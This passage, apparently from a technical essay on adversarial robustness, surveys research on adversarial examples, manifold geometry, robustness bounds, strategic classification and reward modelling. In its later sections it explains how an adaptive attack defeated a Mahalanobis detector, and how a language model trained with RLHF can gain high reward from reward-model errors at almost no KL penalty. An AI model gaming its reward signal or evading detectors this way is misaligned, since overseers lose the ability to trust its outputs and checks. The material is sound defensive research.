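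In toy examples with two or three dimensions, they could watch both phases. For a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the model but is fairly weak evidence for it, because the average doesn't show the boundary's shape.

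They tested the idea more directly by confining one attack to an approximation of the manifold and another to the directions leading off it. The off-manifold attack needed a much smaller change than the on-manifold attack, and only a slightly larger one than an unrestricted attack. The on-manifold changes made visual sense. For example, to turn a plane into a bird, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings.

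In one experiment in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated the data themselves, so they didn't have to approximate the manifold. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, rotated and distorted them. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image that this process could have produced with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original image. The attacks had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle, and each adversarial example was almost as far from the manifold as it was from the original image.

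This supports premise 1 for ordinary attacks but not premise 2, because the errors are outside the manifold but very close to it. The dimpled manifold model suggests that adversarial training could move them further away. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Shamir and colleagues argue that this deepens the dimples, which lengthens the route off the manifold and leaves the route along it about the same length.

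### Errors on the manifold

Some errors lie on the manifold itself. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used data consisting of two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. Every point on either sphere is legitimate data, so the manifold is known exactly.

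Researchers trained a network to classify points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it, returning the point to its own sphere after every step. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attacker could therefore reach an error near the starting point without leaving the trusted region.

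A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still have errors so close by. After a rotation of the input, it computes

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2$$

and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It is correct everywhere only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so values that are too high offset values that are too low. An attacker can instead move the point towards a single axis where $\alpha_i$ is above 1, and there nothing offsets the mistake. These errors weren't inevitable, because the same network learned all 500 values correctly when it had a fresh supply of data throughout training.

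Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors in more realistic images too. For the letters, they searched by adjusting each letter's shift, rotation and distortion instead of its pixels. For handwritten characters and clothing, they searched a learned approximation of the manifold and found changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

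Stutz and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell roughly along with the error rate on new images, but the success of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The researchers conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are the same mistakes that a normal accuracy test samples. More data therefore helps remove errors inside the trusted region but does little about those just outside it.

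### An experiment with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this with a harder visual task and far more data. Each image is 60 by 60 pixels and shows a squiggly curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the SineNet version of the data, a program draws the curve from 1,200 random numbers and works out the true label. An attacker who changes those numbers instead of the pixels stays on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats could also recompute the label after each attack, so they didn't count an image as an error if the attack had changed its true label.

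They trained a standard image network on 66,355,200 images without repeating any, and tested it on 98,304 others.

| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | On pixels, L2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Clean | On the manifold, most damaging size | 94.8% |
| With random noise added | On pixels, L2 size 0.15 | 92.84% |

Confining the attacker to the manifold cut the share of wrong labels from 87% to about 5%. In the last row, the attacker could change pixels, but training had widened the trusted region by adding random noise with a typical L2 size of 4.8. About 7% of labels were then wrong. Both ways of controlling for off-manifold moves therefore eliminated more than 90% of the errors.

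The remaining errors were mostly on hard images. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from one with the opposite true label. About 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 6% of all images. Errors from the on-manifold attack were also closer than usual to the true dividing line, though not as close as ordinary mistakes.

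This is strong evidence for a version of premise 1, that with enough clean data, most of the errors an attacker can exploit lie off the manifold. The two attacks aren't strictly comparable, because a change to the 1,200 numbers has no fixed equivalent in pixels, but Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack and reported the most damaging. A bigger limitation is that the result depends on the amount of data. With about 33,000 training images instead of 66 million, accuracy on unaltered images was only 89.35%, so many more errors must have been on the manifold.

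The same experiment is evidence against premise 2. An L2 change of 0.15 spread over 3,600 pixels averages 0.0025 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one gray level out of 255. The attacker had to leave the trusted region, but any plausible penalty per unit of distance would have added up to almost nothing.

Training with noise made the attacker go further, though it may not work as well on larger images. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the images' width and height, accuracy under an attack with the same change per pixel was 88.52%. They don't expect the method to scale indefinitely, and they note that a similar approach worked much less well on photographs.

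### Why a small set of errors can be close to everything

Geometry may be part of the explanation. In a space with many dimensions, even a small set can be close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It is easiest to see on a sphere of radius 1.

1. Pick a random point on a sphere in $n$ dimensions. The squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$ and a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 3{,}072$, that is 0.018.
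2. Choose any direction as "north". A point's height above the equator is one coordinate, so nearly every point is within a few multiples of 0.018 of the equator.
3. Suppose the classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. Height roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.018, and the top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. The cap therefore begins at a height of about 0.042.
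4. A typical point near the equator has to move only about 0.042 to reach an error. Even a point three standard deviations south of the equator has to move only about 0.096.
5. The cap is the best case for the defender. A theorem known as an isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap leaves the average point furthest from an error.

On an ordinary globe, by contrast, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of about 78 degrees, far from the equator.

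Gilmer and colleagues summarise the relationship as

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\mu$ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, $d$ is the best achievable average distance to an error, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations at which the top share $\mu$ of a bell curve begins. The table gives the distances in radii.

| Dimensions | Errors on 1% of the sphere | Errors on one-millionth of the sphere |
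|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 (32-by-32 colour image) | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 (224-by-224 colour image) | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so all of these moves are short. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only about doubles the distance the attacker has to move. These errors are on the sphere, so the attacker never leaves the trusted region.

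Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the 500-dimensional spheres. For the networks whose error rate they could measure, the average distance to an error was always close to the maximum that the formula allows. On these data, changing the network design would not move errors much farther away unless it also reduced the error rate.

### Bounds for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, derived similar bounds without assuming that the data cover the whole sphere evenly. They make three main assumptions:

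- The classifier assigns a class to every point in the space.
- The class under attack receives at most half of the space.
- The data in that class are not too concentrated. On the sphere, $V_c$ is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread, so a class spread evenly over half the sphere has $V_c = 2$.

The other classes then receive at least half of the sphere between them. By the isoperimetric inequality, almost every point is close to a region that large. Shafahi and colleagues show that with probability at least

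$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

a random input from the class is either misclassified already or within $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different label, measured along the surface. With $n = 3{,}072$ and $V_c = 2$, this covers at least 97% of inputs for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it covers all but about one in 3.7 million.

Images don't lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues also treat the cube in which every pixel value is between 0 and 1. The corresponding probability for L2 changes is at least

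$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U_c$ is the highest density of the class and an even spread over the cube gives $U_c = 1$. If $U_c = 2$, an L2 change of 1 is enough for 99.9% of inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, that averages less than five gray levels per value.

The same expression applies to L-infinity changes but gives a much weaker guarantee. At 8/255, the most common L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, it gives no guarantee.

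A third bound covers attackers who can change a few values by any amount. If they can alter $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ values, they succeed with probability at least $1 - 2U_c e^{-\varepsilon^2/n}$, again counting inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. With $U_c = 2$ and $n = 3{,}072$, altering 136 values is enough to succeed on 99% of inputs.

All three bounds count any change of label, even if the altered image belongs to the new class. If two classes meet along a border, a small move will always carry some nearby inputs across it, and a perfect classifier should change their labels. The bounds therefore limit how far the attacker has to move an input, but they don't show that the classifier mislabels the result.

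### Which data escape the bounds

The third assumption probably fails for real images. If every image in a class used only the darker half of each pixel's range, the class would fit inside a fraction $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, so $U_c$ would be at least $2^{3072}$. The L2 bound would then guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. Real photographs are much more concentrated than that because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If the data lie exactly on a thin manifold, the density is infinite and the bound doesn't apply, although Shafahi and colleagues point out that it can apply again once random noise has thickened the manifold.

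High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier easy to attack. Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. The L2 change needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the change was no less visible. Shafahi and colleagues prove that when digits are enlarged by turning each pixel into a block, the limit on how robust any classifier can be also grows with the width of the image. Adversarially trained classifiers followed this pattern, but classifiers with ordinary training became easier to fool on the larger digits.

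The complexity of the images seems to matter more than their number of dimensions. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, but Shafahi and colleagues found classifiers of the photographs far easier to attack than classifiers of the digits. They attribute this at least partly to the photographs being more varied and therefore less concentrated.

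Gilmer and colleagues checked how far away the geometry of real digits allows errors to be. They constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 from the average digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. So a classifier could, in principle, force attackers to move about five times as far without making fewer mistakes on ordinary digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

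A classifier can also avoid this result by answering "don't know", which breaks the first assumption. The proof shows that most inputs are close to the region outside their own class. If the classifier must label everything, that region consists entirely of other classes, so a short move can produce a wrong label. If it can refuse, it can surround each class with a zone of refusals, so a short move produces a refusal instead. How much further the attacker must go to get a wrong label depends partly on how far apart the classes are and on how well the classifier recognises unfamiliar inputs. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service still needs only a short move into the refusal zone. Refusal also doesn't remove errors on the manifold, where the inputs look familiar.

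### What networks do away from the data

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a theorem about convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an entire image. "Most" means that the weights are random, so the theorem describes networks before any training. For a fixed input $x$ with $d$ values, one step in the direction of the gradient flips the network's yes-or-no answer with probability at least 95%. If most of the values in $x$ are not close to zero, the step's L2 length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, that is about 2% of the input's L2 length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design.

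The idea of the proof is fairly simple. With high probability, the network's output is at most some constant $a$ in size, and its slope at $x$ is at least some constant $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the slope changes by at most $C/3$, so it stays above $2C/3$. Following the slope over that distance changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the answer flips. The full proof replaces this continuous path with a single step.

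The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, the operation that a network applies between its linear steps. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, a very common activation that has a sharp corner, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it. Random networks also have no training data, so they have no trusted region to leave. Still, the theorem suggests that training has to create distance from the boundary. Shamir and colleagues likewise found in their CIFAR-10 experiment that the boundary was already close to the test images before training began.

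Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

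$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their main directions. If the samples varied equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio would be 3.

For natural CIFAR-10 images of a single class, the ratio is about 10. For a standard network with 0% robust accuracy, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the network is confident about a very wide range of inputs that look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 in the most robust. Salvatore and colleagues also found that both random noise and natural images were further from the perceptual manifold when the ratio was lower.

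The paper explains this with a toy model. A flat $d$-dimensional sheet in $D$-dimensional space has no extent in the other $D - d$ directions. Each of those directions adds $1/6$, on average, to the squared distance between the sheet and a random point in the unit cube. A sheet with few dimensions is therefore far from most points. In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for sheets with few dimensions to about 50 for those that filled the space.

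The correlation is useful, but the method may produce some of it. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to random noise, each sample is still mostly noise, which varies in every direction, so a short distance almost guarantees a high ratio. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test images they label correctly. The study doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would itself make a network robust.

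Salvatore and colleagues also looked at individual samples. Nearly all resembled noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a related experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They attacked adversarially trained classifiers with L2 changes of up to 30, compared with a difference of about 130 between two typical photographs in the same collection. The altered images also changed what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size did not. Against classifiers like these, the attacker has to move further, and towards images that people also assign to the wrong class. This makes an attack harder if it depends on people still seeing the original content.

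## Under what conditions does the cost rise with distance?

Adversarial training can increase the distance an attacker must move from a trusted input to cause an error, but this helps the defender only if moving farther also costs the attacker more. Whether it does depends partly on the classifier and partly on things that training can't change, such as how similar the classes are and what other options the attacker has.

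### The classes must be far enough apart

Suppose an attacker can move any image by up to $\varepsilon$ in L2 distance, and a picture of a 3 lies within $2\varepsilon$ of a picture of a 7. The attacker can move either picture to the point halfway between them. The classifier then receives the same image in both cases and can give it only one label, so it must get one of the two wrong.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses this fact to calculate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. The method takes $n$ inputs from each of two equally common classes and connects any two inputs of opposite classes that lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. It then pairs up as many connected inputs as possible, using each input at most once. Every pair forces at least one error, so if there are $m$ pairs, any classifier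 gets at least $m$ of the $2n$ inputs wrong.

The best classifier makes exactly $m$ errors. By König's theorem, some set of $m$ inputs contains an endpoint of every line. Outside this set, any two inputs from opposite classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the areas that the attacker can reach from the two classes don't overlap. If errors are allowed on the $m$ inputs in the set, a classifier can label all of these areas correctly.

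For example, suppose one class has inputs at 1, 2, 10 and 20 on a number line, the other has inputs at 3, 11, 30 and 40, and $\varepsilon = 1$. The lines connect 1 with 3, 2 with 3, and 10 with 11. At most two pairs can be formed without sharing an input, because 1 and 2 can each pair only with 3. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 2 out of 8, which the classifier achieves by getting only 3 and 11 wrong.

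For whole distributions, this becomes a problem in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here, moving between two inputs costs 0 if they are within $2\varepsilon$ and 1 otherwise. If $C_\varepsilon$ is the lowest average cost of turning one class into the other, then

$$\text{lowest possible error rate} = \frac{1 - C_\varepsilon}{2}.$$

In the example, half of each class has a free partner, so $C_\varepsilon = 1/2$ and the error rate is again 1/4.

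The bound also applies to an attacker who weighs cost against gain. If each unit of distance costs him $p$ and he gains $G$, under the deterrence rule he moves at most $G/p$, so the classes need to be more than $2G/p$ apart. If only spammers alter their mail, a gap of $G/p$ is enough. In the earlier email example, the discs of familiar spam and familiar legitimate mail are about 5.9 apart, so a spammer who can move 6 can make some of his messages identical to legitimate ones on the measured features.

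Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bound for three pairs of classes, using 2,000 training images per class: handwritten 3s and 7s, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated, in that an attacker needs a much larger L2 budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Yet adversarial training stopped working at an L2 budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on the digits and 4.8 on the clothing. A wide gap between classes makes a robust classifier possible, but training may not find one. The classes may also be closer together than this sample suggests, since more images would probably include more close pairs.

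The distance between two classes also depends on the norm. Suppose one strong feature averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, and 400 weak features average 0.1 and −0.1. All the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With no attacker, the best classifier uses all 401 features and has an error rate of about 0.2%. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can shift every feature by up to 0.1, which is enough to cancel the difference between the classes in every weak feature but only moves the strong feature's averages to 1.9 and −1.9. The lowest possible error rate rises to about 2.9%, and the best classifier ignores the weak features.

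### Suspicion must grow along every route away from the data

A defender can penalise an unfamiliar input only if they can detect that it is unfamiliar. An obvious signal to try is the classifier's confidence. Most neural networks score each class and convert the scores into confidences that add up to 100%, so a class with a large lead gets a confidence close to 100%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network can become more confident, rather than less, as an input moves away from the training data. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A network of ReLUs therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the class scores are linear. If an attacker multiplies an input by an ever larger number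 $\alpha$, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the fastest-rising class score and the others keeps growing, and so does the network's confidence in that class.

Suppose there are two classes and the lead is $0.5\alpha$. The confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5\alpha}},$$

which is 73% at $\alpha = 2$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. The theorem covers almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes' scores have exactly the same slopes within a region. A penalty for low confidence would therefore shrink as the attacker moved further out.

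Some other designs become less confident far from the training data. A radial basis function network, for example, computes its scores from functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, the scores are therefore nearly equal, and with ten classes the confidence in each approaches 10%.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident and then forced it back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. They tried two remedies. The first trains the network to have equal confidence in every class on noise. The second also searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and trains on that point too.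 The table shows average confidence for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Input | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76% | 76% | 76% |
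| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63% |

Training on worst-case noise lowered the network's confidence on noise without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images. It did not affect confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which have much the same structure as the training images. Confidence therefore drops as an attacker moves inputs towards noise, but the attacker can avoid this drop by moving them towards other photographs instead.

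The defender could instead measure distance directly, but some inputs far from natural data still receive their original label. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack by requiring each image to move at least a given L2 distance and searching for changes that kept the original label. This worked on nearly every CIFAR-10 image he tried, even at a distance of 16, which is about the size of the image content. The network remained almost 100% confident. In a pilot study with five people, recognition fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8% at that distance. A second network, not used in the search, kept the original label on about half of the images.

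Borji then tested several detectors, setting each to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. Detectors based on confidence flagged none of the altered images. A Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the network's internal features are from those of the training data relative to their natural variation, flagged all of them. It did so even at an L2 distance of 1, where people still recognised 88% of the images and the network labelled them correctly. A penalty based only on that measurement would apply to inputs that cause no error.

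At larger distances, it is less clear that the network is right. If hardly anyone can see a horse in the picture, the label "horse" is correct only in the sense that the picture used to show one. It may be sensible to refuse to label such images, but only because they have lost their content, and distance is a poor measure of that loss.

The detector also stopped working once the attack included it. When Borji added a small penalty on the detector's measurement to the attack's search, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The images still moved a distance of about 12 from their starting points, as far as before, but by the detector's measure they were back in the trusted region. The attack evaded a second detector fitted to different data equally well.

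### Every route must have a price

The cost also doesn't rise with distance if the attacker can make a series of changes at no cost. The spammer's swap of "money" for "cash" is an example of what Li and Vorobeychik call feature cross-substitution. It also occurs outside spam. Several Unix commands can display or copy a file, so a detector that looks for only one of them will miss malicious scripts that use the others.

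Their cost function makes the discount explicit. Let $x^A$ be the message the spammer would ideally send and $x'$ the one he sends instead, with each feature equal to 1 if a word is present and 0 if not. Let $F_i$ be the set of features that can stand in for feature $i$, including $i$ itself, and let $a_i$ be the importance of feature $i$ to him. The cost is

$$c(x', x^A) = \sum_i \;\min_{j \in F_i,\; x'_j \ne x^A_j} a_i\,|x'_j - x^A_i|.$$

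A group in which nothing has changed adds zero to the cost. Suppose "money" and "cash" can replace each other and both have an importance of 1. Deleting "money" without a replacement has a cost of at least 1. Replacing it with "cash" has a cost of zero, because the formula subtracts the old word's value of 1 from the new word's value of 1. Ten such swaps change 20 features, so the L1 cost is 20, but the cost to the spammer is zero. Real substitutes are rarely perfect, so the true cost is probably above zero, though it can be far below 20.

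Developers can open these routes by accident. They often train a filter on only the most informative words, because extra features make it more likely to fit chance patterns. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 features. The lowest error rate tended to require more features when the attacker could respond than when the attacker could not. A word that adds little to accuracy on ordinary mail may still be worth monitoring because a spammer could switch to it.

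*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) describes a "cost floor" in phishing detection. Suppose 60% of phishing pages can each evade a detector through a single change of cost 1, the lowest cost of any change. Then the minimal evasion cost is at most 1 for more than half the pages, so the median is also at most 1, even if every other change is made more costly. This follows almost directly from the definition of minimal evasion cost, but it identifies what the defender can do. The defender can raise the cost of the lowest-cost change, stop relying on the feature it affects, or measure that feature in a way that is harder to manipulate. A different classifier helps only if it reduces the share of pages for which that change is enough.

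### The defender must know the attacker's costs

Even when every route has a cost, the defender may estimate the costs wrongly. Suppose a university wants to admit applicants whose natural test score is 10 and reject an equal number whose natural score is 9.9. Admission is worth 2 to an applicant, and the university believes that coaching costs 1 per extra point, so it sets the threshold at 11.95. At that price, applicants starting at 10 would buy the 1.95 points they need, but those starting at 9.9 would need 2.05 and wouldn't buy them, so the rule would separate the two groups perfectly.

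If coaching actually costs 1.05 per point, reaching the threshold from 10 costs about 2.05, so no one gets in. If coaching costs 0.95 per point, reaching the threshold from 9.9 costs about 1.95, so everyone gets in. An error of about 5% in either direction makes half of the university's decisions wrong.

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) proves that linear classifiers face this problem in general. It uses a matrix $\Sigma$ to set the cost of moving in each direction. For any two different matrices, however similar, there is a set of data on which some classifier makes no errors under the first cost, but every classifier that achieves this gets half of the labels wrong under the second. This is a worst case, because the data are chosen to exploit the defender's particular mistake.

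They also examine two classes whose inputs form round, bell-curve clouds of the same width. Let $s$ be the distance from the centre of each cloud to the midpoint between them, and let $u$ be the defender's error in predicting how far people will move, both measured in standard deviations. His error rate then rises by

$$\frac{[\Phi(s)-\Phi(s-u)]-[\Phi(s+u)-\Phi(s)]}{2},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$ standard deviations. The first bracket is the accuracy he loses on one class, and the second is the accuracy he gains on the other. Suppose $s = 3$. If $u = 1$, the error rate rises by only about 1 percentage point. If $u = 3$, it rises by about 25 points. On data like these, a modest mistake does modest harm.

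A small error in estimating a feature's cost can cause a large error in predicting movement if the cost is low. Suppose success is worth 1, and the defender thinks a feature costs 0.02 per unit when it really costs 0.01. The defender expects people to move up to 50 units, but they can move up to 100. With the same absolute error on a feature that costs 1 per unit, the prediction is off by about 1%. Low-cost features therefore need the most accurate estimates. With many features, the errors can also add up.

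In the university example, assuming that movement is easier than it really is would lead to a threshold that is too hard for qualified applicants to reach. This problem depends on honest people also responding to the rule, so it matters less in spam filtering, where most legitimate senders don't rewrite their mail to suit a filter. There, the main drawback of the assumption is that the filter may block legitimate mail unnecessarily.

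Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing a range of plausible costs and training the classifier to do as well as possible under the worst cost in that range. Their training method also penalises the largest change in score that a person can make without exceeding the highest total cost he will accept. If the cost is a weighted sum of feature changes, this largest change equals that highest total cost multiplied by the highest ratio of a feature's weight in the classifier to its weight in the cost. The penalty therefore reduces the classifier's reliance on features that are easy to change. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that the method approaches the best worst-case result, as measured by their training objective. The guarantee holds only if the true cost lies within the chosen range, and a wider range forces the defender to be more cautious.

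Experiments with particular attackers can look more encouraging than the worst case. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, report that their defence still worked despite mistakes in its model of the attacker. They tested it on spam and handwritten digits, whereas the worst-case theorem uses data constructed to be adversarial.

The defender's actions can also change costs. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and its price fell too. Families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities instead. A college that later restored the test requirement couldn't assume its old cost estimates still applied.

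*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, first presented in 2025, models this over two admission rounds. The college knows the costs in the first round, and the weight it gives each feature then determines the range of costs applicants may face in the second. In experiments based partly on real admissions data, a classifier optimized for both rounds traded some accuracy in the first for better performance in the second. This could help a defender who knows roughly how his decisions affect prices, but he needs to model the market as well as the attacker.

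### The price must outgrow the payoff

If moving farther from trusted inputs also earns the attacker more, a rising cost may not deter them. An attacker who pays 10 per unit of distance and earns the square of the distance loses money on any move shorter than 10 units and profits from any longer one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is a learned judge, like a classifier, and training can push the language model towards responses that it overrates. To limit this, developers penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour. They usually measure the departure by the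 Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the original probability of response $x$ and $P(x)$ is its new probability. The original behaviour plays the role of the trusted region, and the divergence is the price of leaving it.

Whether high reward requires a large divergence from the original model depends on how rare extreme rewards are under that model. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the chance of a reward above $t$. The reward distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, there are new behaviours with both arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence.

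The proof leaves most responses alone and gives a total probability of $c/t$ to those with rewards above $t$. These responses add at least about $c$ to the average reward, because they earn more than $t$ with probability $c/t$. When $t$ is large, the divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

The table takes $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, with a light one, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

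| Reward threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it after training | Divergence with heavy tail | Divergence with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In each row, the average reward rises by at least about 10. With the heavy tail, the model can achieve this with almost no penalty by very rarely producing an extreme response, but with the light tail, the penalty stays near 10 because extreme responses were so improbable to begin with. If the extreme rewards are errors in the reward model, the high average is not evidence of quality, and the responses may be no more useful than before training.

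Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true value, and that value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. They examined two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for sequences with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. Producing the highest-reward sequence it found 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. The theorem for heavy tails also shows only that bad low-divergence behaviours exist, and training might not find them.

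The parallel with attacks on classifiers is imperfect because the KL penalty applies to the model's average behaviour, so rare extreme responses add little to it. A defender who penalizes each input separately avoids this weakness, but the penalty for each attack must still exceed the attacker's gain. One option is to limit that gain. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, although it can create others. For instance, a trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap. A benefits agency could similarly cap what it pays before further checks, which would limit the gain from a single successful disguise but not the total from many.

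| Condition | Reason | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classes are far enough apart | Otherwise the attacker can make inputs from both classes identical | A 3 and a 7 within $2\varepsilon$ of each other |
| Suspicion grows along every route | Otherwise distant inputs look familiar | ReLU networks become more confident far from the data |
| Every route has a price | The attacker takes the cheapest one | A spammer swaps "money" for "cash" |
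| The defender knows the costs | He has to predict who will move and how far | A 5% error makes half of a university's decisions wrong |
| The price outgrows the payoff | Otherwise larger departures become profitable | Rare, extreme rewards at almost no KL penalty |

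## Does rejecting unfamiliar inputs force attackers to move further?

A defender who can't make every route out of the trusted region difficult can refuse to label inputs outside it. An attacker then has to look for an error among familiar inputs, and the nearest such error may be further from his starting input.

### Scoring familiarity

A density-based detector gives each input a familiarity score, which is high when many training examples are close by. One version is kernel density estimation. If the classifier assigns the input $x$ to class $t$, the detector computes

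$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

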